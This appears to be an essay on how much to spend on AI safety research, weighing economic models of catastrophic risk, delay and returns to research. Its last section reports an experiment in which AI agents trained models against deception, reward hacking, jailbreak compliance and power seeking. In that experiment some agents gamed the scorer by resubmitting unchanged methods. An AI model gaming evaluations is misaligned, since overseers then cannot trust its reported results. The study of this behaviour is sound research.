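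On Jones's baseline curve, $10 billion would remove about one part in 8,000 of the risk. The first $10 billion would have to be about twelve times as effective as his curve implies to justify the expense. That isn't an extreme requirement, since his parameters describe what a whole year of GDP could achieve, and researchers would presumably start with their best projects. Spending the first few billion is therefore much easier to defend than spending several percent of GDP.

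The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) goes further. It compares Jones's budgets with an estimate of just over $100 million for global AI safety spending in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount. This multiple divides a national budget for all kinds of mitigation by a narrow count of current spending, and it also has the problem with units. A commenter replied that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the official US value of a life. That objection is serious for a donor who values all lives equally and could give to either cause, but it matters less to a government deciding how much to spend on its own citizens' safety.

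### A planner who expects rapid growth

Growiec and Prettner reach much larger numbers in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a social planner in a world where AI systems have taken over the main decisions and the economy grows by 5 to 40 percent a year. People become extremely rich if the systems share human goals and die out if they don't. The planner can pay a fixed share of consumption every year, forever, to guarantee the good outcome.

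They assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so a given percentage cut does the same harm to rich and poor. This leads to a simple formula for the most the planner would pay:

share of consumption = 1 − e^(−discount rate × expected loss of well-being)

With a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance after 50 years, the planner would give up 25 percent. Across all the discount and growth rates in the paper, this share ranges from 12 to 98 percent, which is the basis for the paper's claim that the planner would give up at least 10 percent even at low estimates of the risk. If well-being levels off more quickly as people get richer, as most studies of risk aversion suggest,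 the planner would give up almost everything.

These sums are prices for removing the whole risk, and they apply only after an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner connect the two 1 percent risks with the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk. But their illustration of his views puts the chance that transformative AI arrives and takes over at only 0.5 percent. Multiplying the expected loss by that chance reduces the 25 percent to about 0.14 percent of consumption, or roughly $26 billion a year in the United States. A convinced sceptic could therefore support a sizeable budget if the money were certain to work, but not a tenth of all consumption.

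The results also depend on the ratio of present consumption to the subsistence level, which the published figures imply is about 47,000. With a ratio of 50, the lowest figure in the range would be about 5 percent instead of 12. This ratio matters less when growth is fast, because most of the loss is then future wealth.

### Safety as societies get richer

A related argument is that safety spending should grow faster than consumption as people get richer. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones argued that rising incomes make life more valuable relative to consumption, so it can be best to slow or even stop the development of dangerous technologies. The utility function in his 2025 paper has the same property. When consumption doubles, the value of life, measured in years of consumption, more than doubles. If the risk and the elasticity stay the same, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption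 more than doubles too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) accounts for the danger that growth creates. As *The Economics of p(doom)* describes the model, the hazard rises with consumption and falls as people accumulate "safety goods". A society that recognises the growing danger moves resources into safety, so the risk rises and then declines. In a later version by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, humanity survives in the long run only if the share of output not consumed approaches 100 percent quickly enough.

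These models support spending a rising share on safety, but they don't show that today's share is too low. They can also support faster growth. Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that a society might do best to get through the dangerous period quickly and reach the wealth that makes safety affordable. Jones found in 2024 that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality.

### A third of research budgets

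In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to what these organisations spend on capabilities.

Advocates of more safety spending argue that some problems need dedicated research because larger models and more computing power alone won't solve them. Examples include overseeing systems that produce false but convincing answers and testing whether a system behaves differently when it knows it is being evaluated. By their account, few people have worked on many of these problems, and only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, so more research may still make good progress. They also think that preparing too late would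 be far worse than preparing too early.

The argument about neglect is the most useful for a budget decision, because it concerns marginal returns. If researchers have hardly started on a problem, the best projects are probably still available. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problems may need breakthroughs, and that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. They give no calculation to support a third rather than a fifth or a half. Their category also covers more than most developers count as safety research, including work to reduce bias and defend society against AI-enabled attacks.

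In the earlier illustration with 100 units, where safety received 6 and the elasticity was 0.1, moving another unit to safety was worthwhile if the loss from a catastrophe, D, exceeded 600. If the elasticity stays at 0.1 and capability work keeps the same value, moving the last unit needed to bring safety to a third is worthwhile only if D exceeds about 4,000. With an elasticity of 0.01, D has to exceed about 34,000. Someone can therefore believe that safety research deserves more than it gets now and still reject the proposal to give it a third.

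The break-even values are much lower if capability research is itself dangerous, because doing less of it then also lowers the risk. If each unit of capability research adds 0.05 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, as in the earlier illustration, the break-even values at a third fall to about 1,400 and 1,900.

### Consumption and research budgets

Neither Jones's model nor Growiec and Prettner's includes this effect, because in both, safety spending comes out of consumption. A country could follow Jones's advice by paying for university research, government testing and defences against engineered viruses, without any laboratory changing how it splits its budget between safety and capability research.

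For a single developer, as in Gan's model, more computing power for safety means less for capability research or customers. The resulting loss may be greater than the lost consumption in Jones's model if the capability research would have led to new medicines. If the research would have made a catastrophe more likely, the shift may instead be a net gain. A large national budget for reducing AI risk is compatible with either outcome.

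Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund safety research. Such a tax would pay for safety work and also make capability research more expensive. Finding the best rate would require estimating the benefits and dangers of the capability research that the tax discourages, and his model includes neither.

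## The case that the present split is defensible

Jones's 2025 model of safety spending leaves out the benefits of capability research, but in earlier work he weighed them against the risk of extinction. He found that people should sometimes accept a large risk, which gives developers one reason not to slow down. Other defenders of the present split argue that delay is dangerous too, that safety teams couldn't use much more money yet, or that money spent later will achieve more. Developers add that published figures understate how much safety work they do, and some researchers think the risk is too small to justify doing more.

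### Benefits large enough to offset the risk

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for what AI offers. In the simpler of its two models, running an advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction a year. People should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth to the risk. In the United States the current figure is about six times.

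The time this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption would be 55 times higher and the accumulated risk of extinction would be one in three. If well-being levels off faster, as economists more often assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a risk of 4 percent. These results assume a 1 percent annual risk, which Jones describes as "completely made up", and at 2 percent a year they should never start.

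His second model is a single choice between adopting AI, with an immediate risk of extinction, and never adopting it. If well-being has a ceiling and AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Because of the ceiling, even infinite consumption would raise this cutoff only to 7.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the cutoff rises to 29 percent.

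Longer lives matter so much in the model because they add years of life, which extinction takes away. The value of the future is roughly maximum well-being divided by the sum of a 1 percent discount rate and the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers that sum from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the future a third more valuable. That gain offsets a 25 percent chance of extinction, and faster growth accounts for the other four percentage points.

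A society can use these cutoffs to decide whether to adopt AI at a given risk, but not how much to spend on lowering that risk first. A society that would accept a 29 percent risk should still cut a 10 percent risk to 5 percent if it can do so cheaply. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety investment, and that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further. Large benefits from AI also make safety research more valuable, because extinction would destroy those benefits too.

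*'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post by Houlden (2024), extends Jones's model by adding the option of pausing for safety work. Houlden assumes that AI would bring 30 percent growth, and that a six-month pause would cut the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases the pause does more harm than good because it postpones the growth. It helps when well-being levels off slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. The best case adds 3.27 percent to the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4 percent.

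Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause. If the annual risk falls by about 10 percent for each year of waiting, a five-year pause lowers it from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. In his original results, the best choice in many cases was not to pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code and said that, with a corrected version, pauses are worthwhile in some additional settings. He also warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless someone invests in safety research while it lasts.

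### The danger of standing still

A pause looks worse if the world is already dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from state risk, a hazard that depends on the level of technology and accrues for as long as the world stays at that level. A society that moves through a dangerous range twice as fast spends half as long there and runs half the risk. A society that stops developing keeps its present hazard forever, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

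Growth also makes people richer and so more willing to give up consumption for safety. In a simulation where the current hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the probability of long-run survival is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of a December 2025 revision that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually positive and "may easily be high".

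The newsletter post *AI acceleration* took the 2024 version as support for its view that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all", but the paper doesn't go that far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their basic result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In one of their examples, technology makes the world more dangerous while safety tools improve at their own fixed pace. Speeding up the technology alone can then reduce the chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero.

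Speed also doesn't reduce step risk, the risk that comes with each advance, if the pace of advances doesn't affect that risk. According to a passage from the newer version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases step risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Carl Shulman, whom a commenter quotes under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected instead that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper treats policy on existential risk as if the whole world decided it together.

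As Gan points out, Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the speed of technology, whereas a budget split also affects its direction. Moving resources from capability to safety research is a form of differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom defines as slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating those that reduce existential risk (quoted in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, 2022). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of this could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Someone who thinks stagnation is dangerous can therefore still want safety research to get a larger share of the budget.

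Bostrom (2026) has since made a different case against long delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that aligned superintelligence could extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. When he assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

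He counts only people alive today, and he cites his own 2003 finding that very long delays can be best if future generations count too. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects to the paper on moral grounds. He reads it as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom takes the pace of safety progress as given, but a larger safety budget could increase it. Faster progress would lower the risk at any launch date, and in his model very fast progress also makes an earlier launch best. People who want superintelligence soon therefore have a reason to fund safety research. However, Binder warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that selfish actors would accept larger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk.

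### How much delay a larger safety budget would cause

A shift in the budget would cause much less delay than a pause. Suppose a laboratory doubles safety research from 6 to 12 of its 100 units of computing power by taking 6 units from capability research. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, capability research advances with the square root of its computing power, and the frontier reaches its endpoint in 18 months. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same model, implies that the shift would postpone the endpoint by about 11 days, or about 15 days if progress were proportional to computing power instead.

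The table below shows how many percentage points the risk would have to fall to make up for a delay, under Jones's second model (with halved death rates) and a simple version of Bostrom's. The figures are additional calculations based on their assumptions.

| Model and initial risk | One year's delay | 11 days' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% | 0.46 | 0.014 |
| Jones, 1% | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Bostrom, 10% | 2.2 | 0.07 |
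| Bostrom, 1% | 2.4 | 0.07 |

On Bostrom's assumptions, a full year's delay can't be worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent, because the expected loss from the delay is greater than the expected loss from the risk itself. But at a risk of 10 percent, doubling the safety budget would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to 9.93 percent, an elasticity of about 0.01. On Jones's assumptions, an elasticity of 0.002 would be enough.

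This calculation leaves out competitors, and it would fail if safety research took many more than 6 units of chips. Still, it suggests that the benefits of AI and the dangers of delay are strong arguments against a long pause but weak ones against a moderately larger safety budget.

### Whether safety research could absorb more money

Even an elasticity of 0.01 might be too much to expect if there were nobody to do the extra work, and funders describe a shortage of people. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving write that they expect to direct about $1 billion of AI grants from their main donor in 2026. They see many critical gaps for which they have received no good applications. Filling those gaps means working out what the field needs and finding people to do it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing proposals. They closed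 an open call for proposals to free up staff time for this work.

Funding for AI safety may soon grow faster than the number of people who can spend it well. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and says they could give that much every year if one forecast of future giving is right. Experienced researchers can supervise only a few newcomers at a time, so a sudden increase in grants could pay for many weak projects.

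Both organisations were encouraging readers to become grantmakers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of funding opportunities, suggests that some good projects still lack money. It describes many small projects and independent researchers that the large funders miss. Outsiders can't tell whether such a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. The two accounts are compatible if the scarce resource is the staff time needed to match money with projects.

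A shortage of this kind is a good reason to increase grants gradually but a poor reason to keep the total low for long, because a funder can pay to train grantmakers and mentors. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, by a member of its technical safety team, rejects the idea that grantmakers matter only through their decisions on borderline proposals. If grantmakers can also help create good projects, hiring more of them would raise the amount of money the field can use.

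Laboratories can find experienced people more easily because they can transfer their own capability researchers. OpenAI's 77 percent increase in safety and alignment workweeks came partly from such transfers.

The limit applies even less to computing power. Giving an existing safety team more chips requires no grant review or new mentor. If safety progress also grew with the square root of computing power, doubling a team's chips would raise its output by 41 percent with the same staff. If people were the main constraint and the exponent were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the gain would be 7 percent. No laboratory has published the figures needed to choose between these values. Coding agents should raise the exponent, though, because they let a team use computing power to do research work.

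### Spending later, on better models

Even if safety teams could use more resources now, they might achieve more with them later. Bostrom makes this argument most clearly. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which techniques will carry over. Once a laboratory has built AGI, its researchers can study it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

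The strategy works only if the laboratory pauses. Bostrom says that the pause may depend on company leaders or policymakers, and that a badly implemented one could do more harm than good. A donor or safety team that saves its resources for the pause is relying on a decision that other people will make under pressure.

Researchers would also need to develop better tests before the pause, because those tests would be most useful at its start. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, researchers get better at testing a system as they make it safer. The model's tests can separate clearly terrible systems from the rest, but they can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

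Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about timing. In his model, safety research builds knowledge that scales down every later hazard, so knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger. Computing power for customers becomes more valuable as the models improve. When the computing power for safety research is taken from customers, it is therefore usually best to spend more of it near the start.

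This result assumes, as Gan states, that danger ends when the frontier is complete, that lost services count equally at every date, and that safety learning depends on the share of computing power rather than the amount. If learning depended on the amount, the case for spending early would be weaker, because the same share buys twice as many chips six months later. In his 18-month scenario, a laboratory that kept its safety share constant would do 57 percent of its safety computing in the last six months.

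The shortage of experienced people also weakens the argument for waiting. If training a good safety researcher takes years, someone who expects a short and very productive period later should start training people now. This suggests spending on staff early and on chips later, though safety teams still need some chips now to learn their trade.

### Safety work in every team

Developers also object that the published figures miss much of their safety work, as Anthropic did when it disputed the Glass.ai staff count. According to Mint, a Google DeepMind spokeswoman said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company, and OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing.

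If everyone outside the 3.4 percent in safety roles spent a twentieth of their time on safety, its share of staff time would more than double, to about 8 percent. Headcounts can also be a poor guide to results. According to Mint's column, one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, the guidelines that govern how Claude behaves, and a core team of roughly a dozen did most of DeepMind's prizewinning work on protein folding.

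The objection applies less to Anthropic's 6 percent, because the company classified the computing power itself and could see what each team was doing. But its rule excluded work that helped capability and safety equally, so the figure probably misses some embedded safety work. If the true safety budget were 12 units rather than 6, the break-even loss in the earlier illustration would double from 600 to 1,200 at an elasticity of 0.1. More safety research would still be worthwhile for anyone who estimates the loss at 2,000.

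Some developers also argue that they need frontier models to study frontier risks. Bostrom's account of what researchers can learn from the real system supports this. The argument gives a safety-focused laboratory a reason to build such a model or get access to one, but it doesn't determine how to use the chips afterwards, because safety researchers can study a finished model for months without anyone training its successor.

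### Very low estimates of the risk

The remaining defence is that a catastrophe is too unlikely to justify much spending on safety. Yann LeCun is a prominent proponent of this view, but many people who oppose slowing AI down don't share it. *AI acceleration*, for instance, accepts that AI may be dangerous, but expects richer and more advanced societies to handle the danger better.

A very low estimate usually implies a safety budget below the present one. The rule for the best split can be rearranged to give the best number of safety units:

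s = e × p × D / v

The table uses a loss D of 2,000, a net value v of 1 per unit of capability research, and an elasticity e that is assumed to be the same at every level of spending.

| Probability of catastrophe | Best safety budget, elasticity 0.01 | Best safety budget, elasticity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 units | 0.2 units |
| 1% | 0.2 units | 2 units |
| 3% | 0.6 units | 6 units |
| 10% | 2 units | 20 units |

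Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should want at most 0.2 units of work on preventing catastrophe, a thirtieth of the 6 units that safety receives in the illustration. They could still support the other 5.8 units for different reasons, such as making products more reliable or preventing ordinary misuse, but they would need to calculate those benefits separately.

### Which arguments defend the actual figure

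With these values, a budget of 6 units is right only if the elasticity times the probability of catastrophe equals 0.003, for example with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 3 percent. None of the arguments for the present split establishes such a combination. The benefits of AI and the losses from delay raise v, which supports a lower safety budget but does not determine how low. A low estimate of the risk supports a budget well below 6 units, and the prospect of better research later supports starting with a low budget and raising it as models improve. If the claim about embedded work is true, laboratories already spend more on safety than the published figure.

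The argument from the shortage of experienced people comes closest to justifying an actual budget. If a funder has already backed every good project its staff can find, its current spending is about right until it can hire more staff or attract better proposals. A laboratory could similarly defend its division of computing power by showing that its safety teams have no promising experiments delayed by a lack of chips. Anthropic's 6 percent may be right for that reason, but the company hasn't published the evidence.

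## What is known about the returns to safety research

A laboratory that gives its safety teams more chips or people needs to know how much the extra work lowers the probability of catastrophe, and whether a further increase would lower it by as much. In theory, the relationship between resources and risk could take several forms. Most of the evidence comes from other sciences or from experiments on small AI models, and it measures research output rather than risk.

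Returns to research are logarithmic if each doubling of total effort achieves the same amount. They follow a power law if output grows in proportion to effort raised to a fixed power, such as the square root. They are all-or-nothing if the work has no effect until it reaches a threshold and then solves the whole problem. Calendar time can also limit returns, because some experiments have to run one after another and some of the systems that researchers need to study don't exist yet. (Jones's curve, in which each equal increase in spending removes the same fraction of the remaining mitigable risk, is a further possibility.)

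### A rule for problems of unknown difficulty

The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate returns when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten. The derivation, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, starts with a problem that stays unsolved until total effort reaches a threshold, which could be anywhere between a low value x and a high value y.

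Someone who is very unsure of the threshold has no reason to think it more likely to lie between 1 and 10 units of effort than between 10 and 100. The probability is therefore spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, on which each multiplication by ten covers the same distance. The chance of having solved the problem by the time total effort reaches z is the fraction of the scale covered so far:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

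Suppose cumulative effort on alignment so far is 1 unit, and the threshold for success is log-uniformly distributed between 1 and 10,000 units. Each doubling of effort then adds ln 2 / ln 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units adds as much as going from 1 to 2, but takes a thousand times as much effort. The marginal return at effort z is 1 / (z × ln(y/x)), where x and y are the lowest and highest possible thresholds, so it is inversely proportional to the effort already made.

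The rule is meant for cases in which no tenfold range of difficulty has more than about a 30 percent chance of containing the threshold, and in the illustration each has a 25 percent chance. The return to a doubling doesn't depend heavily on the upper limit, which is the hardest part to guess. Each doubling adds 15 percentage points if the limit is 100 instead of 10,000, and 5 if it is one million, so a 10,000-fold change in the limit changes the return only threefold.

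If a solution exists but total effort has reached 100 without finding it, the threshold must lie between 100 and 10,000, and the next doubling of effort has a 15 percent chance of success. If there was initially an even chance that the problem was impossible, the failure raises that probability to two thirds, and the next doubling has only a 5 percent chance of success.

The rule can be converted into the risk elasticity needed for a budget decision. If solving alignment would remove the whole risk, a 1 percent increase in cumulative effort raises the chance of success by 0.11 percentage points and cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 0.11 percent. But a budget covers only future work. If that work will triple the present total before the danger arrives, the elasticity with respect to the whole future budget is about 0.08. If only half the risk can be mitigated, it is about 0.04.

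These values are much closer to the 0.1 in the earlier illustration than to Jones's rough figure of 0.01. But they are based on the assumption that a solution could turn up at any moment. If the easiest plausible solution requires ten times today's effort, a small increase achieves nothing and the elasticity is zero. In its post, the Global Priorities Project notes this difficulty with the example of nuclear fusion, which another $100 today will clearly not solve today. It replies that extra effort now should be judged by how it changes the outcome later, when the total is larger. This reply works if later funders will bring the total into the plausible range before the danger arrives.

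The rule also fails when people know something definite about the problem's difficulty. If any solution must include a long and predictable programme of testing, spending less than that programme costs can't succeed. If there is a slow but dependable method, the threshold can't exceed that method's cost, and much of the probability is concentrated at that cost.

### Whole fields of research

Alignment is probably a collection of problems rather than a single one. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns in fields with many unrelated problems should again be roughly logarithmic, because researchers solve the easy and valuable problems first. Progress should then be steady if resources grow exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher described this pattern in 1978, finding that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew linearly while resources grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs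 in the United States have followed a similar pattern.

Returns may be better than logarithmic in young fields. In one of the studies that Cotton-Barratt cites, Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with its square root in new ones. Safety research is young, so this is modest evidence that its returns are still better than logarithmic. However, the number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress.

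The best-known study of falling research productivity is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen, Michael Webb and Charles Jones, whose models of safety spending are discussed above. They measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an outcome, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it. Chip density kept doubling, but each doubling eventually required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity fell by about 7 percent a year over a little more than four decades.

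A constant safety budget will probably also buy smaller and smaller proportional improvements. The 7 percent figure does not apply to safety, because it describes a mature industry with a clear measure of success. It also depends on counting progress in percentages. Recent chip researchers added far more transistors per chip than their predecessors did, even though each contributed a smaller percentage gain. For safety, it isn't clear whether percentage or absolute gains correspond more closely to the probability of catastrophe.

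Logarithmic returns are plausible if each solved problem removes some of the risk on its own, but returns can follow a different pattern if several problems must all be solved. Suppose safety requires solving two problems, each with the range of difficulty in the illustration, and their difficulties are independent. Ten times today's effort on both gives a 6 percent chance of success, a hundred times gives 25 percent, and a thousand times gives 56 percent. Each tenfold increase in this example adds more than the one before, so a small effort looks nearly useless even if a very large one would be worthwhile.

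### How the shape changes the advice

The table uses illustrative figures to compare how much three successive doublings of total effort would add to the chance of success. The first doubling adds the same amount on the square-root curve as on the logarithmic one. The last row assumes that the available people and AI models can absorb only 50% more effort before the danger arrives.

| Shape of returns | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
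|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 7.5 points | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Square root | 7.5 points | 10.6 points | 15 points |
| Known threshold at 6 times today's effort | 0 | 0 | 100 points |
| Logarithmic, with a limit set by calendar time | 4.4 points | 0 | 0 |

Someone who concludes that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as they had thought should double total safety effort if returns are logarithmic. With square-root returns, they should quadruple it, because the marginal return falls more slowly as effort grows. The same disagreement about the size of the loss can therefore lead to a moderate or very large difference in budgets.

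The unit-by-unit rule for the best split fails when a project has a known funding threshold. The next unit achieves nothing unless it completes the total, so the sensible choices are to fund the project fully or not at all. A donor therefore needs to know what other funders will do before contributing. If a project needs $10 million and has $4 million, a $1 million contribution is wasted unless someone provides the other $5 million.

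If calendar time limits safety research, a laboratory can gain more by starting earlier or postponing a dangerous release than by raising this year's budget. Suppose that a year's safety progress is proportional to that year's budget raised to the power 0.1. To make six years' progress in five, the laboratory would need about six times the annual budget. If the power were 0.5, it would need about 1.4 times the annual budget.

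If returns depend only on total research effort, a grant made now adds less the more that total grows before the danger arrives. In the logarithmic illustration, a grant that adds 10 percent to today's cumulative effort raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point if the danger arrives now. If the total would grow eightfold before then, the same grant adds only 0.13 percentage points. Cotton-Barratt argues more generally that, because someone will often do the same research later, the value of doing it now lies in the extra progress at each future date. Early safety work is worth more than this calculation implies if later researchers can build on it or learn from the people who did it.

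### An experiment with automated researchers

The most detailed recent evidence on the output of safety research comes from work on automating it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could develop training methods that make other models behave better. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

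The agents worked on ten failures. Some were forms of dishonesty or false confidence:

- deception, when a model under pressure states something it internally represents as false
- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- concealing uncertainty
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants

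The others were compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards), obedience to instructions hidden in documents or tool results, power seeking, social bias and privacy violations.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's findings before trying again. The process ran for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test data.

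Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 would close half the gap. For each failure, they combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

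The scores rose on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri, an automated auditing tool that holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, found improvements in almost every case. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so a gain on a single safety benchmark is weak evidence of safer behaviour.

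### The comparison with human ideas

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then implemented each idea and used it to train the target model three times, with different random seeds.

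The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the method behind it look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true quality. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because there was also an improvement on unseen tests, but the size of the advantage over people remains uncertain. Researchers at frontier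 laboratories might also have produced stronger ideas, given more time and resources.

Running the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. The difference is smaller for a complete search. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. There were about four human ideas for each failure, so the researchers' time cost up to roughly $5,000 per failure. None of these figures includes the work of choosing and checking the tests or the chips used for training, and 150 half-hour runs would take about 75 chip-hours.

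The experiment gives some evidence about which inputs matter. Agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Larger training sets did not improve scores. When the team removed the forum where agents shared findings, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, and removing the literature review reduced it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. But each of these percentages comes from a single run, and the two starting percentages differ by about as much as the forum seems to contribute.

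In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, a dataset of only about 2,400 examples brought the model's score to 65 percent on a Petri audit covering the ten failures. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the Petri score throughout, and Anthropic's training also has to deal with problems outside the ten.

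The study's curves of the best score against the number of methods tried may be its most useful part for budget decisions, because they are a rare measurement of the returns to safety effort. They come from cheap half-hour experiments with quick feedback, scored on a benchmark. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of autonomous work, since each trial would take much longer. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

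### From fixed failures to lower risk

Researchers can count papers, benchmark gains and fixed failures, but the expected-loss rule requires an estimate of how much the research lowers the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a method halves the rate of deception in every model trained with it. If developers use it for half of the models that matter, and deception accounts for 10 percent of the probability of catastrophe, the method lowers that probability by 2.5 percent. If deception accounts for only 1 percent, the same method with the same benchmark score lowers it by 0.25 percent. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour in tests, but no benchmark could measure future adoption or deception's share of the risk, and they did not measure either.

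Safety research can be valuable without fixing a model or improving its score. For example, a team that discovers a dangerous tendency before release may lower the risk by persuading its company to wait. Other research may raise the risk by making people too confident. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. They say that much of alignment consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so a developer could wrongly conclude that its next system was safe, even if the agents doing the research were not trying to sabotage it.

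Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by choosing tasks with tests fixed in advance, but they still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they report came from a confirmed case of cheating. Their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, though, and a count of fixed failures would be much less reliable if they were.

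A usable measure of the returns to safety research would have to relate growth in resources to improvement in an outcome, as Cotton-Barratt's method does for medical research. If medical research resources grow by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3 percent increase in resources yields about 0.6 months, assuming research is responsible for the whole improvement. For safety research, there are some figures on the growth of resources, such as OpenAI's 77 percent increase in workweeks, but there is no outcome measure comparable to healthy life expectancy.

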